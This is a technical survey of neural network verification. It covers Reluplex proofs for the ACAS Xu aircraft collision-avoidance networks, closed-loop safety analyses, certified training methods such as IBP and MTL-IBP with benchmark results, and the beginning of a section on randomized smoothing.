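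- **Property 3.** If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn. For all inputs with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.
- **Property 8.** If vertical separation will last and the previous advisory was weak left, the network advises either weak left again or clear of conflict. The region is 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, with both speeds between 600 and 1,200. The intruder is behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading.

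Before this, engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient.

### Splitting cases on a small network

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how a proof over a region works. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and it computes

s = x1 + x2 − 1
r1 = max(0, s)
r2 = max(0, s + 0.1)
y = 0.15 + r1 − r2.

The requirement is y > 0.

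Interval bounds place s between −0.2 and 0.2, r1 between 0 and 0.2, and r2 between 0 and 0.3. The lowest y these bounds allow is 0.15 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.15, so a verifier that uses only intervals must return "unknown". As in the earlier two-input example, the bound on y is too low because intervals do not record how quantities vary together, and the calculation uses r1 = 0 with r2 = 0.3 even though r1 is 0.2 when r2 is 0.3.

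A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. In each case its output is a linear function of its input, so the verifier can split the problem where the neuron's input is zero and use the matching linear formula on each side.

- If s ≥ 0, then r1 = s. Since s + 0.1 is also positive, r2 = s + 0.1. Therefore y = 0.15 + s − (s + 0.1) = 0.05, whatever the value of s.
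- If s ≤ 0, then r1 = 0. Since s + 0.1 is at most 0.1, so is r2. Therefore y ≥ 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y is always at least 0.05, which proves the requirement.

Splitting would not have been enough without the formulas. In the half where s ≥ 0, intervals alone place r1 between 0 and 0.2 and r2 between 0.1 and 0.3, and the lower limit on y is still −0.15. A piece of width w gives y ≥ 0.05 − w, so intervals alone would succeed only if the verifier cut that half into at least five pieces.

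Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but the proof only had to split on whether the first neuron was on or off. When it was on, the second had to be on too, and when it was off, the limit on r2 was already good enough. Avoiding combinations in this way is essential for the aircraft networks, since 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that violates the property. If it rules out every case, the property holds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output value not to match what the neuron would compute from the input value.

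1. Find values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits, including the limits that describe a violation.
2. Look for a neuron whose output differs from max(0, input). If there is none, the values are a genuine counterexample.
3. Otherwise, correct one such neuron and return to step 1.
4. If the same neuron has needed correction five times, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off, and search each.
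5. Abandon a case once its limits contradict each other. If every case ends this way, the property is proved.

Reluplex splits lazily, only after corrections have failed. It also tightens the limits on neurons' inputs as it goes, and a neuron whose input has a positive lower limit must be on, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. The proofs of property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network on average, a tiny fraction of 2^300.

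However, Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete, which means that a method that was always fast would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it only requires running the network. The harder part of the argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

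1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, and a single ReLU neuron can compute it. The sum over n clauses reaches n only if all of them hold, so a verifier that decides whether the output can reach n has solved the 3-SAT problem.

The inputs must also be restricted to 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this also admits 0.5, but that is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero for each input is enough.

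### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The table gives the results for all ten properties. The times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same encounters: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
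| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: a turn | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly: a turn | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | violated | 11 |
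| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder after strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The answers took about ten days of computing in total. That was slow, but Reluplex was much faster than general-purpose solvers. It answered each of eight simpler questions about the same networks in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five other solvers answered three and ran out of time on the rest after four hours.

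The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice contradicted the table it was supposed to reproduce. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. The 35 violations of property 2 were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The designers judged this behavior acceptable, so the specification was wrong in this case.

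Reluplex also proved local robustness around a few chosen encounters. For one encounter, the proof took 6 seconds at a perturbation radius of 0.01 and four hours at a radius of 0.1.

The method is sound in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The program regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the proofs but do not guarantee that they are sound.

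Computing time is no longer an obstacle for these networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for the ten properties on a slightly larger set of 186 property-network combinations, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers settled all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out, and all three found that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

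### What the proofs leave out

Each proof covers only its own region, and the region for property 3 is smaller than its description in words suggests. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 covers intruders whose course is up to 2.4 degrees off head-on to one side, but not nearly identical encounters where the course deviates to the other side.

Satisfying Property 3 is also weak evidence that a network avoids collisions. The property requires a turn but doesn't specify the direction, so a network that always turned the wrong way would satisfy it. The aircraft in its region are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, which leaves less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways, but a horizontal distance of under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. If the two are at the same altitude, no advisory can keep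 them apart. The proof is still useful as a check on consistency, because it establishes that the network's alerts have no gap in this region.

A property proved for a network can also fail to hold for the full system. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by considering several possible states of the encounter, weighting the scores for each, and adding them up before choosing an advisory. If clear of conflict comes second in every state, behind a left turn in some and a right turn in others, it can have the best total even though property 3 holds for each state separately. Property 1 is safer in this respect, because if every score is at most 1,500, so is their weighted average.

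### Verifying the networks together with the aircraft

Each of the ten properties describes a single run of one network. In flight, the system issues an advisory every second, the aircraft moves, and the new position and the last advisory determine which network runs next and on what inputs. A closed-loop specification covers this cycle, for example by requiring that two aircraft never come too close if they start far apart. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had proved that the 45 networks meet such a specification.

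Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the system safe under assumptions that favoured it: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided the possible positions, headings and speeds into small cells and rounded every state in a cell to the same values before running the network. One run then gives the advisory for the whole cell, so the verifier doesn't need to analyse the network's layers.

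A program worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, which it divided into 1,267,200 sets of states. For each set, it calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision, and repeated the step. If no earlier states remained, that collision could not happen. If the program reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the system, it had found a path from a safe start to a collision. It then replayed that path on the original networks, without rounding.

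The program usually found a genuine collision within a minute. In one, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving clear of a faster intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. A third collision follows a switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle θ jumps from −π to π. The intruder has barely moved, but the network's input has changed from one end of its range to the other, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the collision.

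They did prove that no collision is possible for fast aircraft, with v_own between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so aircraft would have to use that version. The minimum speed could not be lowered by much, because they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

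Bak and Tran also tested how well simulation would have done by running 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in the earlier evaluation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. The fastest aircraft to collide in those 150 million converging encounters flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 found by the backward search. A developer who relied on one such batch would very probably have concluded that the system was safe in converging encounters.

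These results are consistent with the simulations in which the networks outperformed the table. Those simulations measured overall risk with realistic encounters and sensor noise, and a system can reduce total collisions while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. It is unclear from the collisions whether the compression introduced the faults or the table already had them.

### Closed-loop proofs since then

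Closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced two open-source imitations of early ACAS X designs, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and verified both. According to Bak and Tran, one analysis of HorizontalCAS with both aircraft at fixed speeds took 227 hours of processor time. Their own method proved the rounded version of the bigger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in 60.6 seconds on a large server.

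VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, is now a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. In the task that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at one of four rates. The altitude difference must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot may accelerate more or less in response to an advisory, and the tools simplify this by assuming either the middle acceleration or the worst one.

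| Initial rate of descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Each answer took less than half a second, but the proofs start from a band of altitudes only four feet wide, with a fixed time to the encounter, whereas Bak and Tran covered the full operating range. A violation here is not yet a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

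The other benchmarks in the category include a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft and a cart that balances a pole. None of their controllers has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Small errors in the calculated set of possible states can build up with every control step, and the spacecraft benchmark remains unsolved. The 2025 competition, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) summarise in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues found the returning tools' answers essentially unchanged a year later, although one tool had become much faster.

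Some researchers have returned to using the lookup table for ACAS Xu. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the table into a structure of yes-or-no tests and uses no neural network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid of table and network. A verifier divides the input space into boxes along the table's grid and checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box agree with the table. The system stores table entries for some of the boxes. In flight, it uses a stored entry where there is one and runs the network everywhere else. Because the table is the specification, nobody has to come up with the right ten properties, but any mistake in the table becomes part of what the verifier proves.

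## Certified training on small image datasets

The aircraft networks in the previous section have five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons each. CNN7, the network researchers most often use to study certified training, takes in the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and has more than 10 million weights. A verifier can rarely prove anything about a conventionally trained CNN7 in a reasonable time. Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss so that proofs about the finished network succeed more often, but the network also makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

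### Why proofs fail on ordinary networks

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool but does little to make it easier to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7 on attacked images, and the network still classified 72.41% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at a perturbation radius of 2/255. They then gave a complete verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, and it certified none.

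Ten failures out of ten are weak evidence by themselves, because they are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a verifier on 500 images for up to 600 seconds each, using adversarially trained networks of his own. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 1.2% of images at a radius of 2/255 and none at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, it certified 17.4% at 1/255. "Almost never" is therefore right for CIFAR-10 but too strong as a general rule.

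One cause is that interval bounds widen from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input can vary by 0.01. The interval calculation assumes that all 100 changes push the sum in the same direction, so the neuron's value can vary by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times as much as each input. After seven such layers, the calculated range could be ten million times wider than at the input. The true range is usually far smaller, because many of the changes cancel out.

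A complete verifier can remove this excess by splitting cases, as Reluplex did for the aircraft networks. The computation required grows with the number of unstable neurons, meaning those that some permitted changes to the image switch on and others switch off. Mao and colleagues estimated this number by running randomly altered copies of each image through the network. Unstable neurons were most common after ordinary training and less common after adversarial training. After certified training for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only an estimated 1.0% to 1.5% of neurons were unstable.

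### Training on the bounds

Three groups proposed versions of certified training in 2018. Wong and Kolter enclosed the network's possible outputs in a convex shape, while DiffAI and a method by Gowal and colleagues used intervals. The interval method, interval bound propagation (IBP), is now the basis of nearly all the leading methods for ReLU networks.

IBP describes the permitted inputs to a layer as a box with a centre μ and a radius r, which lists how far each input can move in either direction. If the layer multiplies its inputs by the weights W and adds the constants b, its outputs lie in a box with

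centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs drop out of the radius because an input can move either way. A weight of −2 spreads the output as much as a weight of 2. For a ReLU step, the program converts the box to lower and upper limits, replaces negative limits with zero and converts back.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. The first neuron receives x1 + x2 − 1, which has centre 0 and radius 0.2. Continuing the calculation through the network shows that the output, y = 0.15 + r1 − r2, has centre 0.1 and radius 0.25. Its lower limit is therefore −0.15, the same value at which the plain interval proof failed.

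Certifying a classifier requires bounding its margins, which are the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class. If the lower bound on every margin is positive, the network is robust around that image. The crudest bound subtracts the highest possible score of the wrong class from the lowest possible score of the right one. In the two-input classifier from the first section, this gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and the proof fails. De Palma instead merges the subtraction into the last layer before computing the interval. In that example, this raises the bound to 0.2, the true minimum, so the interval proof succeeds.

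Training needs a single number to reduce. Write m_i for the lower bound on the margin over class i. The verified loss is

L_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It is the usual loss for classifiers with the worst-case margins in place of the actual ones. No permitted change to the image can produce a higher loss than L_ver, whereas L_adv, the loss under an attack such as PGD, may be too low:

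L_adv ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ L_ver.

In the two-input example, the loss is 0.37 on the unaltered input and 0.60 in the true worst case. The crude bound of −1 gives a verified loss of 1.31. Merging the subtraction lowers the verified loss to exactly 0.60, but in a deep network it usually remains far above the true worst case.

Every step of the bound is simple arithmetic on the weights, so a training program can calculate how L_ver changes with each weight and adjust them all accordingly. Suppose the two-neuron network outputs 0.15 + w1·r1 − w2·r2, with both weights starting at 1. Since r1 can be as low as 0 and r2 as high as 0.3, the interval method's lower limit is 0.15 − 0.3·w2. Training raises this limit by shrinking w2, and the proof succeeds once w2 is below 0.5. If both weights shrink to 0.4, the limit rises from −0.15 to 0.03, and the verifier no longer has to split any cases.

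Shrinking the weights also makes the true output vary less. Over the permitted inputs, it used to range from 0.05 to 0.15 and now ranges only from 0.11 to 0.15. This doesn't matter if y only has to stay positive. But a classifier has to give different outputs for a cat and a dog, and smaller weights make that harder.

In experiments, tighter bounds have usually produced worse networks, even though a more precise verifier should not force the network to compensate for loose bounds. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the shape of the loss. With tighter bounds, the loss changes abruptly when the weights change slightly, and gradient-based training works poorly on such a loss.

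### Mixed losses

Training on L_ver alone from the start tends to fail, because the bounds of an untrained network are enormous. Gowal and colleagues started with a perturbation radius of zero and increased it over hundreds of passes through the training images. They also phased in the verified loss by minimising

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver,

where L is the loss on the unaltered image and κ falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows. Researchers later found starting weights and penalty terms that keep the early bounds small, which shortened this phase considerably.

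CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter method, CROWN, for the final outputs. CROWN bounds each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of constants, so it keeps some of the relationships that intervals lose. The original version of CROWN-IBP gradually shifts to plain intervals during training.

The more recent methods combine the bounds with attacks. SABR (2023) first runs PGD to find a harmful change to the image. It then computes interval bounds for a smaller box around that point, with a radius of only τ·ε, where τ is a fraction that the developer chooses. The smaller box always stays inside the permitted region. A smaller box means much narrower intervals in the later layers, so training has less reason to shrink the weights. MTL-IBP (2024) computes the two losses separately and adds them:

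α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP. The best value depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used an α of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even an α of 0.004 can influence the network's weights, because L_ver can be many times larger than L_adv.

A low loss under SABR or MTL-IBP does not prove that a network is robust, since neither loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified accuracy counts only the images on which a complete verifier proves the trained network robust. The training method affects how often the verifier succeeds but not whether its proofs are sound.

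### What certification costs in accuracy

Two groups in 2026 added a second network, called a teacher, to the training. De Palma trained a teacher adversarially, then trained a certified "student" of the same design, with an extra loss term that rewards it for reproducing the teacher's inner-layer values. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained the student to match the teacher's output probabilities instead. The table compares these results with those of earlier methods and of the versions that Kaulen and colleagues retuned. All the networks use the CNN7 design. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent.

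| Training method | Source | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mao and colleagues | 91.27 / not reported | 91.27 / not reported | 47.96 / not reported |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
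| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| Teacher's inner layers | De Palma | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| Teacher's outputs | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At 2/255, the most accurate certified network in the table misclassifies 18% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about twice as many as the same design after ordinary training. At 8/255 the figure is 45%, which would be too high for almost any practical use. The design itself also limits accuracy, since the best ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of any design reach 99.5%. The accuracy lost to certified training looks small on Tiny ImageNet only because CNN7 misclassifies more than half of those images even after ordinary training.

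De Palma's comparison of a teacher with its student at 2/255 shows the benefit most clearly. The teacher classified 88.23% of unaltered images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The student scored lower on unaltered images, at 81.55%, and almost as well under attack, at 70.71%, yet the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500. Much of the teacher's robustness may well be real, but the verifier could not confirm most of it within the time limit.

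Pure IBP training leaves little doubt about the share of images on which a network is robust. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the IBP network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 55.99%, and attacks failed to cause an error on 56.10% of images. The true share lies between these two figures, which are about a tenth of a percentage point apart. MTL-IBP did better on both measures, at 64.41% and 67.69%, but its gap was wider, at about 3.3 points.

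SortNet, a different type of network from 2022, does better at the larger radius. Its scores can never change by more than the largest change to a pixel, so a large enough margin on one image proves that nearby images get the same classification. De Palma's comparison of published results lists it at 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, well ahead of every ReLU network, with 54.84% clean accuracy. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

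It is unclear whether any accuracy has to be lost in principle. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that if images with different labels are far enough apart, a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify. Today's accuracy losses would then come from the training methods. Singh and colleagues examined which image features the proofs depend on. For ordinary networks, the proofs relied partly on features that make no sense to a person. Certified training removed these features, but also some meaningful ones. Proofs for networks that combine certified and adversarial training kept more of the meaningful features.

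### The 2026 reassessment

Kaulen and colleagues object to tables like the one above because each row reports only one of a method's many possible settings. Raising α in MTL-IBP, for example, usually makes proofs easier but lowers clean accuracy. If one paper tunes for certified accuracy and another for a balance of the two, comparing their best networks is a poor way to compare the methods. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, the set of its results for which no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

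The same automatic search covered IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100, and an optimisation program chose each new combination of settings based on earlier results. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so fast incomplete verifiers scored the networks during the search. Only networks on the resulting front went to the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Among the networks that went through both stages, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.76, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the search may have missed some good settings there.

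The older methods can perform much better than their published results. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy in the new search, up from 67.60% and 57.11% in *CTBENCH*. One reason is that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the verified loss because they thought it unnecessary, but the new search showed that it was among the most important settings.

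At 8/255, the four methods performed almost equally well, and each supplied at least one network to the combined front. IBP, the interval method of 2018, reaches 35.35% certified accuracy after retuning, compared with 35.27% for MTL-IBP in the table. Newer losses have therefore added very little at this radius, although MTL-IBP still has about three points more clean accuracy at that level of certification. Progress is greater at small radii, where MTL-IBP certifies 8.5 points more than IBP on CIFAR-10 and 9 points more on Tiny ImageNet.

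Some recent gains are too small to interpret. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from three random starting points, the standard deviation reached 0.5 percentage points, so they disregard smaller differences from earlier results. Melis and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.37 points over the best previous ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Their 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet is also below the 30.67% that MTL-IBP reached with better tuning, so tuning mattered more than the new loss on that dataset.

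These comparisons take a lot of computing. Complete verification of the networks on the CIFAR-10 front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR, or roughly 50 seconds per image and over 130 hours per network on one high-end graphics processor. Finding the settings had taken less than 240 hours per method. Kaulen and colleagues then reduced the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, which cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours. This is a six- to sevenfold saving, although they describe it as more than tenfold. Certified accuracy fell slightly, and the fronts still contained mostly the same networks. Most of the extra time was therefore wasted for the purpose of comparing methods, though a developer who needs a proof for one particular image might still want to wait.

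The reassessment also found a flaw in the scores. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on test-set results, and De Palma acknowledges doing so to stay comparable with earlier work. The statistical argument for trusting a test score assumes that nobody has tuned the network on those images. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search, using a fifth of the training images for tuning and keeping the test images for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every front from this search was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was.

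They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because setting aside a fifth of the training images may also have made the networks perform worse. The percentages in the table, including those from Kaulen and colleagues' main search, are still probably too high.

### Certified accuracy is still a test score

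Certified accuracy, like clean accuracy, is an average over a finite set of images. The network from Melis and colleagues at 2/255 misclassifies 20.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images when they are unaltered. It classifies another 10.8% correctly until AutoAttack alters them. A further 3.3% survive the attack, but the verifier cannot certify them. The verifier certifies the remaining 65.1%. If nobody had tuned the network on these 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy would run from about 64.1% to 66.0%.

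The proofs don't extend to the next photograph from the same source. At a radius of 2/255, each pixel value can change by at most 2 steps out of 255, so one certified neighbourhood contains up to 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147. All 10,000 neighbourhoods together make up less than one in 10^5246 of the possible images of that size. That fraction exaggerates the gap, because most possible images are meaningless noise. But two separate photographs of the same car will almost always differ by more than 2 steps in at least one pixel value, which is enough to put the second photograph outside the region certified around the first.

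A developer also could not close the gap by certifying every possible image. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that no classifier can be robust everywhere unless it gives every input the same class. If a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", someone can turn the first into the second by changing one pixel value at a time in steps of 1/255, and the label must change at some step. The images just before and after that step differ by only 1/255 in one value, yet they have different labels. Success on selected images therefore can't be evidence of robustness everywhere. This is no reason to dismiss certification, because many such borderline images would mean nothing to a person.

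An average also does not show which inputs fail. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Of the 10,000 test digits, 452 had no certificate from any network. If the networks' failures had been independent, almost all the digits would have had at least one. Some images seem to be difficult for all these methods, so a developer cannot count on a second certified network to certify the inputs that the first cannot. If such images are common in a particular application, certified accuracy there could be much lower than on the test set.

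The certificates do not cover other kinds of change. Mao and colleagues tested their digit networks on images with 15 types of corruption that none of the networks had seen in training. Certified training generally helped with blur, noise and pixelation. Despite their better worst-case behaviour under tiny changes, the certified networks did worse than ordinary ones under common changes in brightness or contrast, which affect the whole image at once.

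*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) points out that such certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their results, and rounding alone can make a certificate false.

Singh and colleagues concede that local proofs are "not ideal" but reply that each one covers an infinite set of inputs that nobody has tested. This answers the problem of attacks well, because a sound proof rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the radius. It is a weaker answer to the problem of unseen inputs, because the inputs each proof covers are all near-copies of a photograph whose correct label the developer already knew.

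Another approach covers more inputs but gives up certainty. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaningful inputs with a program that generates them, then estimates robustness over that whole set with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee's value depends on how well the program describes which inputs are meaningful.

### Certifying each input in use

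A developer can also run the verifier on each new input after deployment. The system then answers only if the verifier proves that the predicted class is stable around that input. This way, the certificates apply to the inputs the system receives in use, not just to a sample collected beforehand.

A system can turn local proofs into a global guarantee by refusing to answer near the boundary between classes, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The system answers only when the class is constant within ε/2 of the input. If two inputs are no more than ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. So if the system answers on both inputs, each answer must equal the class of the midpoint, and the two answers agree. This holds for every such pair of inputs, whether or not anybody has tested them. Refusing to answer near the boundary also avoids the impossibility result. The paper's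 network has an extra class for refusals and is trained to use it as rarely as possible.

The check also gives some protection against an attacker who has already altered the image. If a proof succeeds at radius ε and the attacker changed no pixel value by more than ε, the original image lies inside the certified region, so the network would have given the same answer without the attack.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set counts only images for which the network's answer is both stable and correct, but in use the network's inputs have no labels to check its answers against.

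The network from Melis and colleagues would refuse to classify up to 35% of images like those in the CIFAR-10 test set, and a person or another system would have to handle them. Some refusals are unnecessary, because an incomplete verifier rejects some inputs that are robust. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns that relying on such checks also lets an attacker try to cause refusals instead of errors.

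The most immediate obstacle is speed. A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, while the complete verifier averaged about 50 seconds per image on the SABR and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. De Palma accepts that this rules out complete verifiers for real-time use. Interval bounds are fast enough because they need only about two multiplications by the weights in each layer, compared with one in an ordinary run. However, the networks with the highest certified accuracy depend on the complete verifier.

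Kaulen and colleagues retrained several networks with settings from earlier papers and verified them using only CROWN, which does not split cases and is much faster than a complete verifier. For perturbations of up to 2/255, CROWN certified 50.09% of the test images for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR, although the original papers had reported about 63% for both with complete verification. It certified more images, 53.21%, for plain IBP, the 2018 method that preceded both. However, IBP classifies only 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever more computing time to certify a few additional test images.

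## Randomized smoothing and the certification of large image classifiers by sampling

The certified networks in the previous section classify images of at most 64×64 pixels. Classifiers for ImageNet usually take images of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, and in 2019 nobody had made an exact verifier work on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by certifying a different classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a vote. The proof concerns the vote, so it works for a network of any size.

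### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The noise ε consists of a separate random number for each colour value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image x:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

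Write pA for the probability of that class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

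Earlier sections measured a change to an image by the largest change to any single colour value. This section uses Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could move one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Spread evenly over a whole ImageNet photograph, it is about two thirds of a step per value.

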